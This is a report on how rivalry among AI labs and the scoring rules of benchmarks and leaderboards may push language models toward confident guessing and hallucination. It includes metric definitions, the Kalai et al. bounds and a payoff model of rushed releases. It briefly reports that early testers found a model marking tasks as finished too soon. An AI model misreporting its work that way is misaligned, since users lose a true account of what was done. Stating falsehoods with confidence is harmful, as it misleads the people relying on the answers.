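# Competition among AI labs and the factual accuracy of the models they release

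## The labs, their releases and how factual error is measured

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable large language models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's models run the chatbot ChatGPT, Google's research arm, Google DeepMind, makes the Gemini models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. The three companies sell to many of the same customers and release new models within weeks of one another. Their models still state falsehoods with confidence, an error that researchers call hallucination. It is an open question whether close competition leads labs to put effort into new abilities that they could have put into reducing these errors.

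It is hard to tell whether competition among AI labs affects the factual accuracy of the models they release, partly because "release" can mean several things and partly because the ranking of two models can depend on the measure of error.

### How the labs earn money from models

All three labs sell app subscriptions to people and companies, and charge software developers for use of an API, an interface that lets developers' programs send text to the model and receive text back. The API price is per token, which is a word or part of one. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship of November 2026, and a quarter of that for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Anthropic had set the same $8 and $40 eight days earlier, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude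 Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both labs had cut their prices by a fifth from the same starting price, according to Willison (2026) in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. Google charged less than both, launching Gemini 4 Argon in October at $2 and $10, with a rise to $4 and $20 due after 30 November, according to Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026).

Google also has income from other businesses. Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reports that its parent company, Alphabet, took in nearly $120 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with growth driven by cloud services and search. Paying subscribers can use Argon in Google Search and in the Gemini app, which has passed one billion monthly users, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026). In principle, these businesses make it easier for Google to wait before a launch,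 but they also give it more to lose if false answers appear next to its search results.

Labs charge for subscriptions and tokens, and neither price depends on whether the answers are right. Errors therefore cost a lab money only indirectly, when customers leave, refuse to buy or sue.

### What counts as a release

A lab's own staff use a new model first. Anthropic's engineers, for example, used Claude Fable 5.2 before launch to complete software migrations that Anthropic says would otherwise have been infeasible. The lab may then open the model to selected users in a staged release. In a public release, anyone who signs up or pays can use it.

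OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and promised it to paying users and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Google announced its own model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). A very limited group of testers working on cyber defence had it first, according to *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026). Google took about two weeks to widen access. Its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, also went to selected users first, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of the labs.

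Anthropic offers one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The practice of restricting access goes back to early April 2026, when Anthropic began a strictly limited distribution of Claude Mythos Preview (*Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*). In *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, Semafor (2026) likened OpenAI's approach in September to Anthropic's.

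Axios reported that OpenAI had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after finding that the model might be able to discover and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. The concern was that the model would succeed at this, not that it would make factual errors. A staged release also gives outsiders a chance to notice false answers, but a lab that chooses early users for their skill in cyber defence will learn less about factual accuracy than about security.

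### Two runs of releases

In November and December 2025, Google released Gemini 3, then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) credits Google's launch with starting this run of releases and describes the other two mostly by their results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Claude Opus 4.5 helped Anthropic regain the lead on some coding benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 made gains on difficult reasoning. OpenAI also reported about 30% fewer hallucinations in GPT-5.2's "Thinking" mode than in GPT-5.1, so a lower error rate was already something a lab would advertise while competing.

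The second run, in the autumn of 2026, was denser.

| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Selected organisations; paying users promised access within days | Axios |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | A small group of testers | Schenck |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Developers, businesses and paying subscribers | Newsroom America |
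| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Selected users | Artificial Analysis |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | All users; the Mythos version by application | Anthropic |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Paying subscribers and developers | Rojas |

GPT-6.2 Astra came out only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. The table leaves out smaller models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which Schenck noted were both released in the few days before Google announced Argon.

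Some of these releases were plainly aimed at rivals. Google released Argon to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). OpenAI's launch material for GPT-6.2 Astra claimed that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, released eight days earlier, on a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Close release dates alone are weak evidence that one lab was responding to another, because when each lab releases something every few weeks, almost any launch will fall close to a rival's, whether or not anybody moved a date. Google's months of delay also suggest that a lab under pressure can still be late.

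### Measuring factual error

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that a language model generates. In one example, the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their co-author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked for his birthday and got three wrong dates.

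A model's reply to a question with a single right answer can be right, wrong or an abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share that it answers wrongly. Accuracy alone does not determine the error rate, because the other replies can be any mix of wrong answers and abstentions.

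Calibration is a separate measure of how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers, about seventy of them are correct. A model can know little and still be well calibrated. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply say so when asked a question in the language, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to determine how confident to be in its answer.

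Two tests recur in the evidence on hallucination, SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions with one right answer each, and some models now score close to 100% on it. AA-Omniscience, built by Artificial Analysis, is harder. An automated system drew 6,000 questions from authoritative sources across 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering, and filtered them for difficulty by trying them on models from many labs (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The model under test gets no web search or other tools. It is instructed to answer only if confident and told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

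A second model then sorts each reply into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. Write $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the number of replies in each group, in that order. Jackson and colleagues then define:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

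$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions. The index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

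OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" to mean the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Artificial Analysis defines the term differently, so one model can have two very different "hallucination rates" on the same test. The rest of this report uses Artificial Analysis's definition.

OpenAI's own example shows how much the choice matters. Its post lists SimpleQA results for two of its models, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini. These results come in three groups, so $p$ is zero, and the formulas above give the following:

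| Measure | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% | o4-mini |
| Error rate | 26% | 75% | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
| Abstention | 52% | 1% | – |
| Hallucination rate | 26 / 78 = 33% | 75 / 76 = 99% | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
| Index | 22 − 26 = −4 | 24 − 75 = −51 | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
| Share right among answers given | 22 / 48 = 46% | 24 / 99 = 24% | GPT-5-thinking-mini |

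The accuracy of o4-mini is two points higher than that of GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it also gives 49 more wrong answers per hundred questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini still scores higher when wrong answers are penalized much less than they are in the index. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores $22 - 26\lambda$ and o4-mini scores $24 - 75\lambda$. These scores are equal at $\lambda = 2/49$, or about 0.04, so GPT-5-thinking-mini comes out ahead whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a twenty-fifth of the credit for a right one.

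The 99% figure for o4-mini means that when the model did not have the right answer, it almost never declined to answer. The share of its answers that were false was lower, at about three quarters.

OpenAI picked this pair to make a point, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Independent results contain the same pattern. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in the first round of AA-Omniscience, although its accuracy was 36% and two lower-ranked models reached 39%.

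The index also has weaknesses. A model that abstained from every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models in that first round. No model came close to doing this, and even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. The index also gives right and wrong answers equal weight, though for a doctor or a lawyer one false answer may well outweigh several true ones. Both AA-Omniscience figures measure how a model answers expert-level questions from memory when explicitly encouraged to abstain. A model could do worse without that encouragement, and a product with web search could do much better on everyday questions.

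Scores from different dates may also not be comparable. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the index, now called the Net Score, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had made public, and corrected faulty ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that models scored on average two points lower on the new version, and in its methodology it warns against comparing the two versions directly. A small drop between a model tested in the summer and its successor tested in November may therefore come from the change in questions.

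### Three claims about rivalry and error

The complaint that competition makes AI models unreliable runs together three claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

Competition may determine what labs improve. Staff and computing power are limited, and a competitor's launch shows a lab which scores it now has to beat. If customers and public rankings reward coding and long tasks more than factual accuracy, errors will persist even where a lab knows how to reduce them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is consistent with this, since it leads with professional work, coding, computer use and lower cost. But an announcement is evidence of what a company thinks will sell, and only weak evidence of where its researchers spent their time. Competition could also reduce errors if buyers cared enough about them. Testing the claim requires finding out what rankings and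 buyers reward, and whether labs respond.

Rivalry may also shorten the time labs have to find errors before they release a model. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops, confusing replies and tasks that the model marked as finished too soon. OpenAI answered that some testers had missed last-minute improvements, so it was evidently still changing the model while they were trying it. These complaints were more about how the model behaved than about its factual accuracy, though, and the overall rate of factual error takes little time to measure. Artificial Analysis published a hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on the day the staged release began. A lab in a hurry is more likely to miss a particular false answer that appears only in some unusual use. Showing that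 rivalry lets such errors through would require cases in which a lab cut testing short because of a rival and more time would have caught the error.

Finally, the training that makes a model better at hard tasks may also make it more inclined to guess. If so, even a lab with no competitors would face a trade-off between capability and low error. OpenAI rejects the strongest version of this claim, arguing that a model can always abstain when uncertain and that good calibration takes much less computation than high accuracy. But if a well-calibrated model declines every question on which it is 60% sure, it gives up six correct answers for every four errors it avoids. Answering more questions therefore conflicts with making fewer errors, even if being more capable does not. Results from recent models are mixed. Artificial Analysis found that accuracy and hallucination rate both rose from Gemini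 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, whereas accuracy rose and the hallucination rate fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

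## How scoring rules and public rankings reward guessing

A lab that chooses between versions of a model by the share of questions they answer correctly will tend to choose versions that guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this argument most fully in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology that *Nature* published in April 2026. They explain why a model that has only learned to predict text will state falsehoods, and why later training has not got rid of them.

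### Errors that come from predicting text

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Falsehoods in that text can lead to false output, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make errors even if every statement in the text were true.

They do this by comparing the task of writing a statement with the task of judging whether a finished statement is valid. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. The model gives each text a probability, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to texts in $E$. Any such model can double as a classifier that accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false texts, and rejects it otherwise. Half of the classifier's test consists of valid texts, drawn as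 often as they occur in training, and half consists of errors drawn uniformly at random. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of this test that the classifier gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

A model therefore writes errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges them, minus two corrections. The first, $|V|/|E|$, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, $\delta$, is the difference between the shares of the model's output and of the training text that lie above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the two shares differed, the model could predict its training text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, which concerns the probabilities of whole texts and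 not a model's confidence in its answers.

The factor of two comes from the half-and-half test. If the classifier wrongly accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$, while the test draws it with probability $1/(2|E|)$, so the model writes it more than twice as often as the test draws it. If the classifier wrongly rejects valid texts that make up a share $q$ of the training text, its misclassification rate rises by $q/2$. A calibrated model also puts about $q$ of its own probability on texts below the threshold. At most $|V|/|E|$ of that falls on valid texts, since there are at most $|V|$ of them with a probability of at most $1/|E|$ each, and the rest falls on false texts.

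The bound can be very close to a model's actual error rate. Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday, always names a date, and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the classifier misclassifies 50%. With $\delta$ at zero, the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

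Kalai and colleagues go on to estimate how often this happens with arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern and that a model can only memorize. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and let $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the share of them that answer a question which the training data answer only once. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

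where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The result builds on a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many of the species in a sample turn up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all. In the same way, many facts that occur once in training suggest many that do not occur. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* completes the proof with a neat step. Since the training data contain no information about the answers to unseen questions, one can imagine that chance picks those answers after training has finished, and no model can do better than guess them.

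In the paper's example, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training data. This needs a lot of data to hold. With a million examples, the third term of the formula would lower the guaranteed error by about 12 percentage points, to about 8%, while with a billion examples the reduction would be half a point.

Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training data would not solve the problem, because the analysis already allows for them. The supplement describes a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the lower bound. The model memorizes every answer in its training data. On other questions, it abstains at exactly the rate found in the training data and otherwise guesses. That rate reflects how often people say they do not know, so it is no guide to what the model itself does not know.

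The singleton result does not cover all hallucinations. Models often invent references to books and articles, although most publications are mentioned in many places, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model represents the facts badly. The bound also applies only while the model remains calibrated in the sense above, and post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour with human ratings or automatic checks, can undo that calibration. A model that always abstained, for example, would make no errors. This part of the argument does not depend on competition, since a monopolist's model would start with the same errors.

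### Why guessing scores higher than abstaining

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, it can expect $p$ points from answering and zero from abstaining, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the question. The number of possible replies is finite and at least one of them earns the point, so at least one must have some chance of being right.

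Guessing can raise a model's score substantially. For example, a model that can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions without guessing scores 60% if it leaves the other 400 blank. If it answers those 400 at random, its expected score rises to 70%, but it also gives about 300 wrong answers.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If each one costs $L$ points, answering has an expected score of $p - (1-p)L$, which is above zero when

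$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

This $t$, the break-even confidence, is 50% when a wrong answer loses one point, 75% when it loses three and 90% when it loses nine. A test can set the same threshold by giving $t$ points for an abstention and none for an error, because a model should then answer only if its expected score from answering is above $t$. The AA-Omniscience net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, has $L = 1$, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

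This proves which reply earns the higher expected score. Whether models guess more as a result depends on whether training or selection pushes them towards that score, and whether the tests labs care about use this kind of scoring.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing tests. The other two are single tests, SWE-bench, which consists of software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of 2,500 expert-level questions. The four leaderboards used ten different tests, nine of which gave essentially no credit for "I don't know".

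The exception was WildBench, which gives a little credit for abstaining. In this benchmark, another language model rates replies to real users' requests out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest abstention could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

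Ten tests are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence. HELM contains hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know" as a right answer, but its most prominent leaderboard does not include them. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. As Kalai and colleagues point out, calibration does not measure hallucination, because a model that gave only false answers, each with 0% confidence, would score perfectly.

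Right-or-wrong scoring is a fault only in some tests. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, it blamed every major evaluation dataset for perpetuating hallucination, but added that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as coding new features. A programmer can run a proposed fix and discard it if it fails, but a reader who asks for a date often has no similar way to check the answer. The audit's result therefore matters most for knowledge tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and less for coding tests such as SWE-bench.

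Some of the audited tests have since fallen out of use. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, and in September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the hardest part of GPQA from its index because models were scoring close to the maximum. The current index still uses the same scoring rule.

### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests would help much, because a good result on one can lower a model's scores on many other tests. They would rather change how the main tests are scored and tell the model the scoring rules. An open-rubric question states the scoring for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in its instructions. For example, a wrong answer might lose three points, or an abstention might earn 75% of the credit. In either case, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

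Stating the rule also avoids a problem with hidden penalties. The right penalty depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. If the penalty is hidden, the test favours whichever model's level of caution happens to match the examiner's choice. With an open rubric, the same model can guess freely when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini often abstained on SimpleQA and so scored below o4-mini on accuracy, but it scored slightly above o4-mini when both were instructed to give their best guess. In the paper's main experiment, with four models from rival labs, open rubrics also favoured a technique for reducing errors that ordinary accuracy scores discouraged.

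The authors concede that ordinary tests are more realistic in one respect, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. A model could learn to obey stated penalties perfectly and still guess too much in everyday conversation, where nobody states them. The authors also note that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess", which are often the most useful. In principle, a test could keep its rules hidden and score each error by the harm it would do, but somebody would have to put a number on each harm.

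The proposal also depends on the people who run leaderboards. A lab that trained its model to follow open rubrics would gain nothing on a test that still gave no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis has made some changes of this kind outside its main index. The Artificial Analysis Decision Index uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. Its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

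### What fewer hallucinations are worth in a leading index

The main index is the one that draws attention when a lab releases a model. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October 2026 with a one-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5, and Martindale (2026) put that lead in the headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*.

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, launched on 27 October, is a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter. AA-Omniscience counts for 15%, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The index does not use AA-Omniscience's net score, which Artificial Analysis reports separately.

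GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%, according to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Given the index's weights, going from 59% to 11% with no change in accuracy would add $0.05 \times 48 = 2.4$ points to the index.

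These were the leading scores in mid-November 2026:

| Model | Index score | Lead over the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | – |

The scores for Fable and Neon are from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The other three scores follow from the announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra's result.

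Below first place, a 2.4-point difference is worth more than two positions. Carbon would have scored about 57.6 with GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate and fallen behind Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored about 64.4 with Carbon's rate, nearly level with Fable. To gain 2.4 points from coding instead, a lab would have to raise its score on FrontierCode 2.0, which has 15% of the weight, by 16 percentage points. When version 5 launched, Artificial Analysis found that the best model on that test led the three tied for second by only four points.

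Abstaining more often could raise a model's index score even if the model gave far fewer right answers. Accuracy has twice the weight of the hallucination rate, so the 2.4 index points gained by lowering that rate to 11% are worth 24 points of accuracy. The score would rise as long as accuracy fell by less than that. When Gemini 4 Argon drew level with GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis attributed Google's gains to fewer hallucinations as well as better performance on long tasks.

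### When guessing pays in the index

The index has no fixed penalty for wrong answers, so its break-even confidence must be calculated from its two components together. Suppose a model has answered a share $a$ of $N$ questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of $h$. That leaves $(1-a)N$ questions it has not answered correctly. For one of these on which it abstained, let $p$ be the probability that its answer would have been right.

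A right answer would raise accuracy by $1/N$. It would also take one abstention out of the group over which Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate, and so raise that rate by about $h/((1-a)N)$. A wrong answer would leave accuracy alone and raise the hallucination rate by $1/((1-a)N)$. With the weights of 10% and 5%, answering pays if

$$0.10\,\frac{p}{N} \;-\; 0.05\,\frac{ph + (1-p)}{(1-a)N} \;>\; 0$$

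Multiplying by $(1-a)N/0.05$ and collecting the terms in $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-a) + 1 - h}$$

The break-even confidence therefore depends on how good the model already is:

| Accuracy | Hallucination rate 10% | Hallucination rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 56% |
| 50% | 53% | 71% |
| 70% | 67% | 100% |

For a model with 30% accuracy that seldom hallucinates, the index is a little more lenient on guessing than the net score, which has a threshold of 50%. The index is stricter for most strong models because they miss fewer questions, so each wrong answer raises their hallucination rate more.

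Claude Fable 5.2, at the top of the ranking, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, and the formula gives a break-even confidence of 118%, which is higher than any probability can be. Fable would therefore lose points by answering a question it now skips, even if it were certain and correct.

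On 3,000 questions, Fable gives about 2,370 right answers and 360 wrong ones, and leaves 270 unanswered or partly answered. Its accuracy and hallucination rate together contribute about 10.04 points to the index. If Anthropic turned 100 of those 270 into right answers and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise to 82.3%. But the 360 errors would be a share of 530 missed questions instead of 630, so the hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 68%. The contribution to the index would fall to about 9.84 points, even though the model answered more questions correctly and made no more mistakes. If the 100 new right answers replaced wrong ones instead, the contribution would rise. The hallucination rate on this test can therefore rise without the model making more errors, so readers comparing two models also need the error rate, the share of all questions each model gets wrong.

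The rest of the index does much less to discourage guessing. According to the published methods, none of the other eight tests, which have 85% of the weight, gives credit for abstaining. HLE-Diamond, a shorter version of Humanity's Last Exam with 10% of the weight, marks each answer as right or wrong. The coding and science tests mostly require a solution that passes every check. In one test of office software, a model that breaks a safety rule gets no credit for the task, the same as if it had not tried.

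A lab would do best with a model that adapts to each test, abstaining on AA-Omniscience, where the instructions encourage it to, and guessing on HLE-Diamond. If its model instead has one general tendency to answer or abstain, the two tests favor different tendencies. Suppose a model would abstain on the same small share of questions in both, with the same confidence $p$ in its best guess. Guessing on those questions instead gains another $0.10p$ from HLE-Diamond for each unit of that share, and the break-even confidence becomes $1/(4(1-a)+1-h)$. For a model with 50% accuracy and a 60% hallucination rate, the break-even confidence falls from 71% to 42%. Adding one ordinary knowledge test with the same weight as the accuracy component therefore makes it worthwhile for this model to give some answers that are more likely wrong than right.

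### Rankings by human votes

Other rankings depend on what people prefer. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of them, a visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

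Choosing the best of many results inflates a rating even if the versions are equally good. If 27 such versions receive ratings that differ only by chance, the highest will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received about 30%. In their experiments, training on more of this data improved a model's results on Arena-style requests by up to 112% in relative terms.

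The study examined fairness between companies and did not measure factual errors. Votes probably do favour confident answers. Visitors usually do not know the answers to their questions and cannot tell a convincing falsehood from the truth, but they can see that "I don't know" is unhelpful. The WildBench instructions make a similar judgement explicit. However, visitors who do know the answer can vote against a false one, and many requests, such as for a poem or a plan, have no single right answer. The evidence that voting rewards guessing is therefore much weaker than the evidence that right-or-wrong scoring does.

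Since then, Artificial Analysis has made it harder for labs to prepare for its tests. In September 2026 it gave more weight to private questions, in its words "to prevent gaming", and in version 5 tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index. The index still includes comparisons between replies. AA-Briefcase, which gives models long office projects, ranks them by pairwise comparison and has as much weight as all of AA-Omniscience, but it grades them on success at the task and quality of analysis as well as presentation. Presentation can still improve quickly, and according to Artificial Analysis it was where Carbon gained most over Argon on this test.

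Private testing before release also continues. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis helped Anthropic evaluate Claude Fable 5.1 before its launch. There is no sign that Anthropic submitted many versions and picked the best, but a lab that knows its score in advance can consider it when deciding whether to release a model.

### Whether labs train towards rankings

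These incentives matter little if labs build models for their customers and check the rankings only afterwards. Kalai and colleagues claim that developers optimize for test scores throughout their work, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Researchers at OpenAI are well placed to know, but the paper includes no internal records to support the claim. OpenAI also stands to benefit from the claim, because it shifts part of the responsibility for hallucination from the labs to the people who design tests.

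Meta's 27 versions are firmer evidence that a company has used a ranking to choose between models, though Meta is not one of the three labs that lead the market. For those three, the public record mostly shows which scores they choose to publish. Kalai and colleagues note that Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro included results from several of the tests in their audit, and that OpenAI had published results from many of the same tests. They also say that labs often report accuracy as the main result on SimpleQA, although its creators did not intend this. Artificial Analysis uses private questions to prevent gaming, which suggests it believes labs pay attention to its index.

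GPT-6.2 Astra, however, suggests that OpenAI's place in this index was not its top priority. OpenAI could have gained up to 2.4 points by reducing the model's hallucination rate from 59% to Carbon's rate, and OpenAI itself says that a model can always abstain when it is uncertain. It had only three weeks to react to the weights in version 5 of the index, but Artificial Analysis had been publishing hallucination rates for a year. Perhaps OpenAI gives more weight to other tests, or has found that users dislike a model that often declines to answer. It may also be harder than it seems to make a model abstain on one kind of question without making it too cautious on others.

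The evidence does not support the claim that labs tune their models closely to this particular ranking, but Kalai and colleagues' argument does not depend on that claim. A lab has to compare many versions of a model during development. If it compares them by the share of tasks they complete or questions they get right, it will favour guessing even if it never publishes a score. A lab without competitors would have the same problem if it used the same tests. Rivalry makes the problem worse only if a lab loses more customers from a lower place in the rankings than from false answers.

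## Economic models of rivalry over quality

A lab may win customers by releasing a model early, but it may lose them if the model is inaccurate. Economic theory predicts that competition lowers quality when the gain from releasing early is larger than the loss from inaccuracy, and raises quality when the loss is larger. Economic models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about these two effects.

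### An illustration with two labs

The numbers in this example are invented. Two labs share a market worth 100. Each can rush its model out or wait until it has reduced the model's errors. If they release at the same time, each earns 50. If only one rushes, it earns 70 and the other earns 30. A rushed model causes harm of 30. The lab bears a share $s$ of that harm through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, and users and others bear the rest. The first figure in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

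| | Lab B waits | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 − 30s |
| **Lab A rushes** | 70 − 30s, 30 | 50 − 30s, 50 − 30s |

If Lab B waits, Lab A earns 50 by waiting and $70 - 30s$ by rushing. If Lab B rushes, Lab A earns 30 by waiting and $50 - 30s$ by rushing. Either way, rushing adds 20 to Lab A's earnings and subtracts $30s$, so Lab A earns more by rushing whenever $30s < 20$, or $s < 2/3$. The same is true for Lab B, so when $s < 2/3$, rushing is each lab's dominant choice, the better one whatever its rival does.

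But when both labs rush, neither gets a head start. At $s = 1/3$, each earns 40 instead of the 50 it could have earned, and other people bear harm of 40. If $s$ is zero, the labs lose nothing by rushing, and other people bear the full 60. A lab with the whole market to itself would wait at any $s$ above zero, provided the delay cost it nothing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both sides of this calculation. Delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many false answers cause this kind of harm, which suggests that $s$ is low, though its value can be estimated only from court and purchasing records.

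The value of a head start is just as uncertain. A lead of eight days, such as Claude Fable 5.2 had over GPT-6.2 Astra, is worth little if customers can easily switch back. If releasing alone earned 55 against 45, rushing would be worthwhile only when $s$ was below one sixth.

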